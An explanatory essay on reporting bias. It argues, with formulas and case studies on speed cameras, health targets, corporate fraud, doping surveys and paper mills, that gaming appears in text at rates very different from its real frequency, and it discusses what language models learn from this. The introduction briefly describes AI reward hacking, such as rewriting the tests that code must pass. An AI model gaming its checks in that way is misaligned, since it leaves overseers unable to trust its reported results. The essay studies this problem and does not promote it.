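# Why the frequency of gaming in text differs from its frequency in behavior

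## What gaming is and how an act becomes a document

Gaming a rule, a measure or a check means following its literal terms in a way that defeats its purpose. People game exams, tax codes, hospital targets, speed cameras and performance reviews. Other people write about some of this gaming in news reports, court judgments, novels, advice columns and codes of conduct. Gaming therefore has two frequencies, which can differ. The behavior rate is the share of real acts that were gaming, among those where gaming was possible. The text rate is the share of documents about such situations that show gaming.

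The difference used to matter mainly to researchers who wanted to extract facts about the world from text. It matters more widely now because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a corpus, a large body of text collected for study or training. AI systems also game. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, for instance by rewriting the tests its code has to pass. If some of a model's conduct imitates people, then how often it games depends partly on how often people game in the text it learned from, which may be very different from how often people game in practice.

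### Gaming, open rule-breaking and honest error

Speed cameras are a clear example because drivers respond to them in ways that are easy to tell apart. Corbett and Simon (1999), in *The effects of speed cameras*, surveyed 6,879 English drivers in the mid-1990s about their speed on roads with a 30 mph limit. They sorted the drivers into four types. "Conformers" kept to the limit both before and after the cameras came. The "deterred" had slowed down along the whole road to avoid a fine. "Manipulators" braked before the camera and sped up after it. "Defiers" drove well above the limit along the whole road, even past the cameras.

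The manipulators are gaming. The camera is meant to slow traffic along the whole road, but they slow down only at the spot where it measures their speed. The defiers are breaking the rule openly, since they speed even past the camera. The deterred are a borderline case. They slow down only because of the camera, but they do so along the whole road, which is its purpose, so they are not gaming.

Other drivers break the limit by honest error. Corbett and Simon questioned drivers who had paid a fine after a camera caught them, and found that most had been speeding inadvertently, some because they thought the limit was higher. In the AA's *Almost half of drivers admit speeding* (2025), a poll of more than 10,500 members of the British motoring association, 44% of those who admitted speeding said they had not been aware of their speed. A camera photographs these drivers and the defiers alike,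 and it photographs neither manipulators nor conformers, so its photographs can't be used to separate the two groups in either pair.

The other everyday case is a target the British government set in the early 2000s for general practitioners in England to see their patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that because of the target, local health bodies in many cases would not book any appointment more than 48 hours ahead. A patient who wanted to be seen next Thursday had to ring again on Tuesday or Wednesday. Every booked appointment then met the target, but the patient waited as long as before, or longer. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, give this as an example of what they call reactive gaming, and they describe gaming as "hitting the target and missing the point".

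The booking rule broke no law, but the manipulator breaks one between the cameras while passing the check that enforces it. This difference matters for every part of measurement. An act is gaming only in relation to something in particular, so the same act can game a check and simply violate the rule behind it.

Tax authorities draw these distinctions officially. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025), the UK tax authority's yearly estimate of tax that is due but unpaid, describes avoidance as staying "within the letter, but not the spirit, of the law", which is almost the definition of gaming. HMRC separates avoidance from evasion, error and failure to take reasonable care. For 2023–24, it attributed 1% of the unpaid tax to avoidance, 14% to evasion, 15% to error and 31% to carelessness. For the following year, it put evasion at 12%, error at 16% and carelessness at 35%. The 1% is a share of lost money,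 so it doesn't measure how often people avoid tax. HMRC also bases the breakdown partly on assumptions and expert judgement.

Direct counts of gaming proper exist but are patchy. Corbett and Caramlau (2006), in *Gender differences in responses to speed cameras*, compared the mid-1990s answers with a 2003 survey of 1,133 London drivers. The share of manipulators rose from 7% to 39% among men and from 6% to 25% among women. Sampling may explain some of the rise, because the earlier surveys deliberately gathered enough drivers of each type instead of a representative group, but Corbett and Caramlau doubt that it explains a shift so large. The counts also rely on self-report, which is a weakness. In the 1990s surveys, 80% to 98% of drivers whom the researchers had observed at roughly 38 mph or more gave a lower range as their usual speed.

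Bevan and Hood found signs of gaming in 7% to 33% of the English health service organizations that various inquiries had examined. The low figure comes from an audit that found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three of 41 hospital trusts. The high figure comes from a study of ambulance services, which had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In a third of the services, somebody had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. But nobody had audited the figures systematically, and Bevan and Hood call the evidence of gaming largely "serendipitous and haphazard".

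An authority with enough power can use a better method. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) describes checking a random sample of taxpayers and scaling the findings up to the whole population, so the estimate does not depend on reports. Few kinds of gaming have an inspector with that power, so where nobody has counted gaming itself, measurements of fraud, doping and scientific misconduct have to stand in for it. They are reasonable substitutes because a doped athlete who passes the urine test, or an executive whose false accounts pass the audit, has met a check while defeating its purpose. They are imperfect because these acts are also forbidden outright, and the penalties give people more reason to hide them and give investigators and journalists more reason to look. Lawful gaming, such as gaming of the 48-hour booking rule, is probably hidden less and scrutinized less.

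### How a language model learns from a corpus

A language model learns by predicting text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, repeats this over a very large corpus. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes the usual sequence as pretraining on a large unstructured dataset, followed by various techniques to draw out particular abilities. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Another is fine-tuning, which trains the existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Researchers call this synthetic document fine-tuning when the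 texts are machine-written articles, papers and stories made to resemble pretraining text, and they use it to test what a model learns from reading about something.

The link between prediction and frequency is a small piece of mathematics. The usual penalty for a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what came next. Suppose that, after some opening, a share q of the texts in the corpus go on to show gaming, and that the model gives this continuation a probability r. The average penalty is then

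−q ln r − (1 − q) ln(1 − r),

and this is smallest when r = q. A model that predicts as well as possible therefore assigns gaming exactly the frequency that gaming has in the text after that opening. Perplexity, the measure in the OpenAI post's title, is the same penalty in another form, averaged over text that the model has not seen. Its logarithm fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for OpenAI's recent models on the company's main test set. Better prediction in this sense means a closer fit to the text rate. The behavior rate does not enter the formula anywhere, though whether trained models nonetheless correct for the gap is an empirical matter.

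### Reporting bias

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. The term comes from Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), which raised a concern about programs that collect common knowledge from the web. These programs tended to treat whatever was mentioned often in text as common in the world. Gordon and Van Durme tested this assumption on things whose real frequency everybody roughly knows, using phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text gathered around 2006.

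"Murdered" occurs 2,843,529 times in that collection, while "hugged" occurs 610,040 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. "Murdered" is therefore almost four times as common as "breathed", even though everyone alive breathes thousands of times a day. "Was late" occurs about 15 times as often as "was on time" (368,922 against 23,997), but people presumably don't arrive late 15 times as often as they arrive on time. "Won the race" is more than six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

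Crashes are the best of their examples because the phrase counts can be compared with counts of real crashes. Dividing their phrase counts by the number of crashes in the United States in 2006 gives a rough number of mentions per crash.

| Vehicle | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
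| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

A plane crash gets about 2,700 times as many mentions as a motorcycle crash. The absolute figures in the last column are only rough, because the text covers crashes from all years and countries, as well as films and figures of speech, while the crash counts cover one country in one year. The difference between rows is much too large to be explained by this mismatch.

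Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why the frequency of things in text differs from their frequency in the world. The first is that people leave out what a listener already expects, such as the fact that a man has two legs. This follows from the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that speakers try to say as much as is needed and no more. The second is that some subjects attract attention however common or rare they are. From these reasons, they hypothesize that people report what they value even when it is unsurprising, so an account of a forest fire will mention the destroyed homes but not the chipmunks. They also hypothesize that people omit unusual facts that are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's left arm, and that the bias varies by genre. For example, sports pages over-report sport, an encyclopedia and a novel mention different events, and two newspapers may over-report different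 things.

Later work sometimes defines reporting bias more narrowly. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), for example, defines it by the fact that obvious events go unmentioned, and again uses breathing as the illustration. The wider sense is right for gaming, because its hypotheses predict opposite effects on how often gaming appears in text. People rarely write about ordinary compliance because they expect it, which raises the text rate of gaming. A large fraud is surprising and has victims, which raises it further. But a nurse who ticks "checked" on a form without checking does something too trivial to write about, and where every colleague does the same, it is not surprising either. Unlike breathing or plane crashes, gaming can also go unreported because the person who knows most about it usually wants nobody to write about it.

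### From acts to documents

These forces can be put into one formula. Take some number N of acts in a situation where gaming was possible, and let p be the behavior rate, so that pN of the acts were gaming and (1 − p)N were ordinary. Now let g be the average number of documents that each act of gaming produces, counting only documents in which a reader could recognize the gaming. Let h be the average number that each ordinary act produces. Both are what can be called documents per act. The corpus then holds pNg documents that show gaming and (1 − p)Nh that show ordinary conduct. If t is the text rate, dividing one count by the other gives

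t / (1 − t) = [p / (1 − p)] × (g / h).

The odds of gaming in text equal the odds of gaming in behavior multiplied by g/h. Odds are the ratio of gaming to non-gaming, so a rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The crash figures follow the same pattern. In the United States in 2006, the odds of a plane crash rather than a motorcycle crash were 83 to 101,474, or about 0.0008. Multiplying these odds by the 2,700-fold difference in mentions per crash gives odds in text of about 2.2, which is what Gordon and Van Durme found.

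The text rate equals the behavior rate only when g = h, and there is no reason to expect that. The text rate also does not depend on N, so collecting more text of the same kind does not help. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) makes this argument about models trained on images with captions. In LAION, a very large collection of captioned images, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of captions, while language that would teach a model to reason about time makes up about 0.2% of the data. People captioning a photograph seldom say what came before or after.

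For gaming, g breaks into three factors:

g = detection probability × chance that someone writes up a detected case × documents per written-up case.

The detection probability is the chance that someone who could report an act of gaming discovers it. The factors multiply, so one small factor is enough to keep gaming out of text.

Two examples, with illustrative rather than measured numbers, show how large this effect can be. In both, people game on 10% of occasions, and an ordinary act has a 5% chance of leaving a document (h = 0.05).

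The first example is a field prone to scandal, such as company accounts. Suppose a third of the gaming comes to light, in line with one estimate for corporate fraud, someone writes up 30% of those cases, and each written-up case leads to 50 documents. Then g = 1/3 × 0.3 × 50 = 5. Out of 1,000 acts, 100 are gaming. About 33 of those come to light, ten get written up, and those ten lead to 500 documents. The 900 honest acts lead to 45. Gaming therefore appears in 500 of 545 documents, a text rate of about 92%.

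The other example is routine box-ticking, such as signing a weekly safety checklist without looking at the equipment. Suppose one case in 50 comes to light, someone writes up one in 20 of those, and each written-up case leads to a single document. Then g = 0.02 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.001. At that rate, it takes 10,000 acts to produce one document about gaming. Of those acts, 1,000 are gaming, 20 of these come to light, and one gets written up. The 9,000 honest acts yield 450 documents, so the text rate is about 0.2%.

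Gaming is equally common in both fields, but the text rates differ by a factor of more than 400. The text rate is also a poor guide to changes in behavior. If gaming in the scandal-prone field fell from 10% to 1%, half the documents would still show it. If gaming in the checklist field rose to 50%, the text rate would reach only 2%.

Of the invented numbers, h is the least certain because it depends on what sort of text the corpus contains. Public web pages rarely record that a company filed honest accounts, but a corpus that included the filings themselves might hold one document for every honest act. Setting h to 1 lowers the text rate in the scandal-prone field from 92% to 36%, which is still well above 10%. Measuring h would probably improve an estimate of the text rate of gaming in a real corpus more than refining the detection probability would.

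The formula also leaves out the distinction between describing gaming and demonstrating it. A document contains gaming as description when it reports gaming without performing it, as a newspaper article does. It contains gaming as demonstration when the gaming is carried out in the text itself, as in an ambulance log with a falsified response time. Such a log is also unlabelled gaming, meaning that nothing in the text identifies it as gaming, because an entry of seven minutes and fifty seconds reads the same whether or not it is true. Since g counts only recognizable gaming, a falsified log falls among the ordinary documents. Including these documents barely changes the text rate, which drops from 91.7% to 91.2% if each undetected case in the scandal-prone field leaves as much ordinary-looking text as an honest act does. However, some of the supposedly honest text is then gaming.

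### Texts with no act behind them

Unlike the documents discussed so far, many don't trace back to a particular act. A novel about a card sharp, a guide to passing a drug test and a code of conduct that forbids padding expenses all describe gaming without recording a specific instance of it. Articles about trends are similar. In *Millennials lead the 'coffee badging' revolt to protest return to office*, Lichtenberg (2025) reported for Fortune on employees who swipe in at the office, have a coffee and go home, and cited loosely sourced surveys in which 44% of American hybrid workers acknowledged doing it. This one article covers a practice with perhaps millions of instances, almost none of which will ever be documented individually.

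To include such texts, let s be the number of actless documents showing gaming, and r the number showing ordinary conduct, each divided by the number of real acts. The odds become

t / (1 − t) = (pg + s) / ((1 − p)h + r).

In the scandal-prone field, a modest s has little effect on the text rate because there are already 500 news reports. In the checklist field, it has a large effect. Suppose there is one story, warning or guide about signing without looking for every 200 real acts, so s = 0.005, and r is still zero. Ten thousand acts now come with 50 documents that have no real act behind them, in addition to the single report, and the text rate rises from 0.2% to 10.2%. This is almost exactly the behavior rate, but only by coincidence. If the true amount of gaming were halved, the text rate would fall only to 9.6%. Where few real cases get written up, the text rate depends mostly on how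 much novelists, advisers and compliance departments write about gaming, so a match with the behavior rate at one moment is no evidence that the two rates move together.

### What to count

The rates above all count documents, and counting a different unit would change them. In the scandal-prone field, the same affair appears in 50 documents, so counting each distinct case once removes most of the excess. Counting words increases the excess if reports of gaming are longer than passing mentions of honest conduct. The table below uses the same two illustrative fields, leaves out texts that describe no act, and assumes 1,000 words for a report of gaming and 200 for a document about an ordinary act.

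| Unit | Scandal-prone field | Routine box-ticking |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct cases | 18% | 0.2% |
| Documents | 92% | 0.2% |
| Words | 98% | 1.1% |

All six figures correspond to the same behavior rate of 10%. Repetition of famous cases causes most of the gap between 10% and 92%. Counting each case once still gives 18%, because a gaming act in this field is twice as likely as an honest one to be written about.

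Gordon and Van Durme ran into the same issue with real text. They suggest that frequency might track truth better if one counted only distinct references, because song lyrics copied across the web and repeated mentions of the film *True Lies* inflate the totals. They also report results from Knext, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims such as "a person may breathe". Murder outnumbers breathing four to one in their phrase counts, but breathing outnumbers murder in Knext's claims, 41,215 to 16,890, at least in part because the program discards any mention of murder that does not name a victim. For lateness, Knext widens the gap from 15 to 1 to more than 2,000 to 1.

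Rates of gaming in behavior also depend on the unit counted. The driver surveys give a share of drivers, not of trips past a camera. Bevan and Hood's 7% to 33% is a share of organizations, so an ambulance service that altered a few response times counts the same as one that altered thousands. One inquiry they cite found that nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Comparing a text rate with a behavior rate means little unless both rates count the same thing.

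Pretraining largely determines the unit of counting for a language model. The penalty is averaged over tokens, so long documents weigh more than short ones, and a story told 50 times weighs more than a story told once. Developers commonly remove duplicates before training, which shifts the count partway from documents toward distinct cases. But deduplication software can't easily catch 50 articles about one scandal if each journalist wrote their own.

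Even with the unit settled, an imitator relies on the rate of gaming among texts with a similar opening, not the rate for the whole corpus. The opening normally reveals what situation the text concerns and what kind of text it is. Suppose, using made-up figures for ambulance response times, that 90% of newspaper articles on the subject show gaming, 1% of the services' own monthly returns visibly do, and returns outnumber articles by 19 to 1. The overall rate is then a little over 5%, but a good predictor never uses it. It expects gaming nine times in ten after a headline, and one time in a hundred after the first lines of a monthly return. If services in fact doctor one return in ten, the newspaper rate overstates gaming and the other two rates understate it.

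*Express Your Doubts* (2025) illustrates this with a coin toss. If the preceding text says that somebody tossed a coin and always reports the outcome, a language model's probability for "heads" should match the coin's. Without that assurance, reporting bias may make the probability reflect which outcomes people bother to mention. Very little writing about gaming comes with such an assurance. A published random audit more or less does, since the auditors report every case they checked, whether or not they found gaming. Monthly returns written by the people whose performance they measure lack it, as do newspaper reports.

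## Undetected gaming and the honest-looking text it leaves

Researchers can't count undetected gaming directly, so they have to infer it. Sometimes they find a group whose chance of getting caught suddenly rose and compare it with everyone else. More often they ask people about their own conduct in a way that makes it safe to confess. Both approaches usually give rates several times higher than the rate of known cases, though the multiple varies widely between surveys.

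### Company accounts after the fall of Arthur Andersen

Economists who wanted to know how much fraud large American companies hide started from the definition of conditional probability:

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught given fraud).

The share of companies committing fraud equals the share whose fraud is exposed divided by the probability of detection. Anyone can count the exposed cases from lawsuits and regulators' announcements. If 3% of companies are exposed in a year, and a fraudulent company has a one in three chance of exposure, then 9% of companies are committing fraud.

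The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen made it possible to estimate the detection probability, which no public record contains. Andersen audited roughly a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001, including the energy company Enron. When the Enron scandal broke that autumn, suspicion fell on all of Andersen's clients. They had to find new auditors, who did not want to take on an existing scandal. Journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) looked for another Enron. The economists counted only fraud that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. This fraud began before anyone expected the extra scrutiny, so the scrutiny could not have deterred it.

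Turning this into a measurement takes two assumptions: that Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of the fraud among them. The exposed share of former Andersen clients is then the true rate of fraud, and

detection probability = exposed share of other companies / exposed share of former Andersen clients.

Andersen's clients seem to have been typical, even though a court convicted the firm. The conviction was for obstructing justice, not for bad auditing, and an appeal overturned it. The clients did not look worse than other companies on any of eight measures of actual or likely fraud in 1998–2000. By 2004–06, after the scrutiny had faded, the two groups had similar rates of exposed fraud. This also suggests that the scrutiny uncovered fraud that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had only brought discoveries forward,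 the exposed share would have dipped afterwards.

The comparison covered 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large companies, and the economists ran it on four kinds of misconduct.

| Kind of misconduct | Detection probability | Companies exposed in an average year | Companies involved, if detection is 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors brought to light | 0.29 | about 1% | 2.5% |
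| Accounts later corrected for more than clerical errors | 0.34 | 13.5% | 41% |
| Alleged securities fraud that led to a shareholder lawsuit | 0.47 | 3.4% | 10% |
| Misconduct that led to action by the US securities regulator | 0.52 | 2.6% | 8% |

The economists' best estimate of the share of fraud that is detected is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). They pooled the first two rows to get it, because new auditors are most likely to find the misconduct in those rows. So about two-thirds of fraud stays hidden, and in an average year 10% of large companies (7% to 14%) commit alleged securities fraud.

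These rates are lower bounds if the extra scrutiny missed anything. A new auditor would struggle to notice, for example, that a client was fixing prices with a competitor. Undetected fraud among former Andersen clients makes the detection probability look higher than it is and total fraud look lower. The rise in scrutiny of all companies after Enron has the same effect because it narrows the gap between the groups.

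These estimates could instead overstate how much normally stays hidden if nervous new auditors corrected borderline figures that a calmer auditor would reasonably have accepted. This is probably a bigger problem for the 41% than for the 10%, because the 41% includes misreporting that may have mattered little to anyone. The 10% has a different weakness, which is that the companies settled these cases out of court, so nobody proved intent. Still, other methods give figures that are as high or higher. A survey of 169 chief financial officers implied that 18% of firms manage their earnings to misrepresent performance, and a model of executives' behavior produced an estimate that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts, with a detection probability of only 0.06.

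For a corpus, what matters is how much gaming remains among the cases that look clean. If p is the behavior rate and d the detection probability, this share is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

With p = 10% and d = 0.33, about 7% of companies with a clean record are committing alleged securities fraud. For misreported accounts, where p = 41%, the share is 32%. Companies publish their accounts, so a corpus that includes company filings from 1998 to 2005 would include the misreported ones. Nearly a third of the accounts that nobody corrected would contain a misstatement more serious than a clerical error, and a reader could not identify them by their wording.

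### Asking athletes about doping

Accidents like Andersen's collapse are rare, so in most fields researchers have to ask people what they did. Cheats have good reason to lie even in an anonymous survey. Randomized response, a family of survey methods, deals with this by adding noise to each answer. Nobody can tell what an individual's answer means, but the researchers know how much noise they added and can subtract it from the total.

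In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), Ulrich, Pope and colleagues surveyed athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. They used a version of randomized response called the unrelated-question model. Each athlete thought of somebody whose date of birth they knew. If the date fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether it was in the first half of the year. If it fell on the 11th or later, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly used a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. The athlete tapped "yes" or "no" on a tablet, and only the athlete knew which question they had answered.

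Let w be the chance that an athlete lands on the doping question. The first ten days of each month make up 120 days of the year, so w = (365.25 − 120)/365.25 = 0.671. About half of those who land on the birthday question will say yes. If p is the share of athletes who doped, then the share y who say yes should be

y = wp + (1 − w)/2,

and solving for p gives

p = [y − (1 − w)/2] / w.

Suppose 457 out of 1,000 athletes say yes. About 671 of them will have answered the doping question and 329 the birthday question. On average, half of the 329, or 164.5, will say yes about a birthday. This leaves 292.5 out of 671 who said yes about doping, or 43.6%, which is the estimate Ulrich and colleagues reported for Daegu.

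The noise makes the estimate less precise. The estimate's standard error is √[y(1 − y)/(nw²)], where n is the number of athletes. For the 1,203 who took part in Daegu, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if everyone had answered a direct question honestly.

The estimate for Doha was 57.1%. Blood and urine tests at the same events caught only 2 of the 440 athletes tested in Daegu (0.5%) and 24 of the 670 in Doha (3.6%).

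Ulrich and colleagues noticed that estimates of doping were higher among athletes who answered very quickly, possibly because some of them tapped "yes" on every screen without reading. When they removed the fastest 30% or more, the estimates settled at 30–31% for Daegu and 45–49% for Doha. They concluded that at least 30% of the athletes at Daegu and 45% at Doha had doped. They also argued that dishonesty would mostly lower the estimates, since dopers who distrusted the method would answer "no".

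Random answers pull the estimate towards 50% and so inflate a low rate. If 10% of athletes had doped and a fifth of the sample answered at random, the estimate would be 18%. But random answering can't push an estimate past 50%, so it can't explain 57.1%. That would take a lot of athletes tapping "yes" regardless of the question.

The researchers had also tried a different survey format at both events, and *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) eventually reported the estimates. The paper uses separate answers from those behind the earlier figures, though people sometimes describe it as a re-analysis that corrected them. Each athlete read five statements, one about doping and four about birthdays, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement is true about half the time, so the average count should be 2 with no doping and higher with doping. The actual averages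 were 1.80 in Daegu and 1.95 in Doha, counting the button shared by "0" and "5" as zero. Taken literally, these averages would mean a negative rate of doping. Many athletes must have reported too low a number, and the estimate of doping depends on why they did.

Petróczi and colleagues assumed that some athletes ignored the instructions and picked one of the low answers at random. This gave 21.2% for Daegu and 10.6% for Doha. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, pointed out that athletes had to keep the tally in their heads. They assumed instead that anyone might leave out a true statement, by accident or on purpose, and got 36.7% and 39.9% from the same counts. Their model fits the Doha answers better and the Daegu answers worse, and overall the two models fit about equally well.

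| Method | World Championships, Daegu | Pan-Arab Games, Doha |
|---|---|---|
| Blood and urine tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Counting true statements, as Petróczi and colleagues model it | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| The same counts, as Ulrich and colleagues model them | 36.7% | 39.9% |
| Unrelated question, hasty answers removed | 30–31% | 45–49% |
| Unrelated question, all answers | 43.6% | 57.1% |

The methods disagree about which event had more doping. In Doha, the researchers also asked whether athletes took vitamins, minerals or herbal supplements, a harmless question that gives some evidence about which method to trust. Earlier research puts the figure for elite athletes at around 70%. The unrelated-question format gave 70.1%, while the counting format gave 8.6% under the model of Petróczi and colleagues and 55.3% under the alternative. Since the counting format missed so many supplement users, it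 probably missed a good deal of doping too.

This argument is a stronger reason to doubt the lowest doping figures than to believe the highest. Petróczi and colleagues describe another survey that used both formats on the same people. The formats gave similar estimates for supplements said to boost hormones (62.6% from counting, 59.4% from the unrelated question) but very different ones for past-year doping (12.8% and 55.4%). So the gap on doping remains even where the counting format works for supplements, and nobody knows the true figure.

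Direct questions give lower rates. In *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, Davoren, Rulison and colleagues (2024) asked American athletes about each category of banned substance in an anonymous web survey. Of the 1,398 whose answers they kept, between 6.5% and 9.2% reported doping in the previous year, depending on how one treats inconsistent answers. About 1% of the athletes the US Anti-Doping Agency tested in 2021 received a sanction. However, the most common admission was cannabis use in competition, at 4.2%, and only 2.9% admitted to using anything in the categories that mostly contain drugs people take to dope. On that narrower definition, the admission rate is about three times the sanction rate.

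The 2011 events look like outliers compared with the rest of the research. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies that used randomized response or related methods. It estimated that 14.1% of competitive athletes in surveys covering several sports had doped in the past year (confidence interval 8.9% to 21.1%), while about 1% of tests come back positive. In the studies that checked, an average of 29% of respondents had not followed the instructions. *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research* (Petróczi, Sagoe and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating all such figures as bounded indicators instead of definitive rates.

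Tests detect only what is in the body on the day, while the surveys cover a year, so some gap would exist even if every test worked perfectly. We can be fairly confident that tests miss most doping, but not about whether the true rate in a given group is 10% or 40%. Anyone comparing a text rate with a behavior rate from a survey like these should allow for a several-fold error in the behavior rate alone.

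### Admitted misconduct and retracted papers

Scientific journals officially label bad text by retracting it, which means publicly withdrawing an article after publication. Comparing retractions with what researchers admit to gives a rough idea of how much bad text is never labelled.

In *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) surveyed 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands, using randomized response for the two most serious questions. They estimated that 4.3% had fabricated data or results at least once in the previous three years and 4.2% had falsified them. Erasmus Magazine's *Half of scientists sometimes operate in the 'grey zone'* combines the two figures into one researcher in twelve. Most invited researchers did not take part, and those who did may not be typical.

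Other surveys have found lower rates. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* cites three meta-analyses in which 2% to 3% of researchers admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, while 14% to 30% had seen colleagues do it. Several people can notice the same offender, so the second range is not a rate of misconduct.

Retractions are much rarer. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examined 107 million works published between 1992 and 2021 and found about 31,000 retractions, or 0.03%. The rate has doubled every five to six years and reached 0.12% for work published in 2021. A report quoted in infoDOCKET's *Why retractions data could be a powerful tool for cleaning up science* (2025) puts it at about 0.2% for articles from 2022.

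The surveys count researchers and the retraction rates count papers, so dividing 0.2% by 8% does not give a detection probability. To convert one to the other, suppose that 100 researchers each put their name to ten papers in three years, and that every paper has five authors. Together they produce 200 papers. If eight of the researchers fabricate or falsify something in one paper each, eight of the 200 papers are bad, or 4%, which is 20 to 33 times the recent retraction rates. If every paper had a single author, the 100 researchers would produce 1,000 papers, the bad share would be 0.8%, and the gap would shrink to between four and seven times. Repeat offenders would widen it again. The comparison is also inexact because it compares Dutch researchers with papers from the whole world, and because some retractions correct honest mistakes. A reasonable reading is that journals retract between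 a few percent and a quarter of the papers that contain invented or altered results.

Volunteers and publishers have been looking much harder for misconduct, so the growth in retractions is not good evidence that misconduct is growing at the same pace. Venturini and colleagues leave open how much of the rise comes from better detection. In their figures, Chinese papers are retracted at about 4.5 times the world rate and American papers at about a fifth of it, which could reflect differences in conduct, scrutiny or how publishers respond.

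Detection does not always lead to a label either. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites an analysis of more than 17,000 publications that readers had reported on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Journals had corrected only 21.5% of them. For the rest, the criticism is on a separate web page from the article, so a corpus could easily contain the article without the criticism.

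### When the document is the gaming

When an athlete dopes undetected, the gaming happens outside the text, and the race report is written in good faith. In other kinds of gaming, the writing is the act itself. Someone reviews a restaurant they have never visited, or fills a web page with search terms so that it ranks above more useful pages. A programmer whose work must pass a set of tests writes code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers without calculating anything. These texts demonstrate gaming but usually don't label it, because announcing it would defeat the purpose.

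Paper mills are the best-measured example. These businesses fabricate research articles and sell them to researchers who need publications. Peer review and publication counts are checks on whether somebody has done research, but a bought article passes both even though nobody did the research.

Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a language model to recognize paper-mill articles from their titles and abstracts, using 2,202 retracted paper-mill articles and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. They then ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024, and it flagged 9.87% of them. The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% by the early 2020s.

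A flag means only that the wording resembles that of known paper-mill articles. Correcting for the model's mistakes takes much the same algebra as correcting for the birthdays in the doping survey. If the model flags a share s of paper-mill articles and a share f of genuine ones, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

In tests on articles it had not seen, the model caught 87% of paper-mill articles. It wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine articles in one test set and about 1% in another. The 4% false-positive rate implies that about 7% of the cancer papers came from paper mills, and the 1% rate implies about 10%.

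Both figures could still be too high. The genuine articles in the tests came largely from leading journals and from Nordic countries, and ordinary articles by ordinary authors may look more like paper-mill products. The model also flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions, so it may partly be detecting a style of English. Scancar and colleagues reply that it rarely flagged genuine articles in the tests, and that 90% of the paper-mill articles it missed were Chinese, which would be unlikely if it were simply flagging Chinese authors. This is only partly reassuring, because the tests contained few genuine Chinese articles. The figures could also be too low, because the model can miss mills that use templates it has never seen.

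Cancer research is probably worse than average. An earlier estimate for biology and medicine as a whole was 3%, and *Estimating scientific coherence using population-level indicators and research production data* gives 1.5% to 5% for the world's scientific literature.

A search for labels would find few of these articles. Only 2,270 of the 2.6 million cancer papers, or 0.09%, had a retraction that the Retraction Watch database attributes to a paper mill. That is less than a hundredth of the share that the model flagged. Searching for words such as "cheating" or "fabricated" would do no better, because an invented study of a gene in stomach cancer uses the same vocabulary as a real one. The odds formula for the text rate would therefore count nearly all of these articles as ordinary documents.

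Selective reporting is even harder to see, since every sentence in the published text may be true. In the Dutch survey, 17.5% of researchers said they often left valid negative studies unpublished, and 17% said they often wrote too little about the flaws in their work. Suppose 20 teams test a treatment that does nothing, using the conventional threshold at which one test in 20 gives a false positive. On average, one team will find an effect. If only that team publishes, the literature contains one honest report of a treatment that seems to work. Reading that report wouldn't reveal the gaming, which consists of leaving the other 19 results unpublished.

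Some articles fall between these cases because their images show traces of a problem. The Scientist's *Inside the Scientific Community's Research Integrity Crisis* describes two researchers who were reviewing animal studies of stroke. Using an AI tool, they found potentially fraudulent or duplicated images in about 40% of the papers. That figure covers a single topic, and it is not a rate of fraud because some duplicates are careless mistakes. The evidence was in the images, so a corpus that keeps only the text of these papers would lose it.

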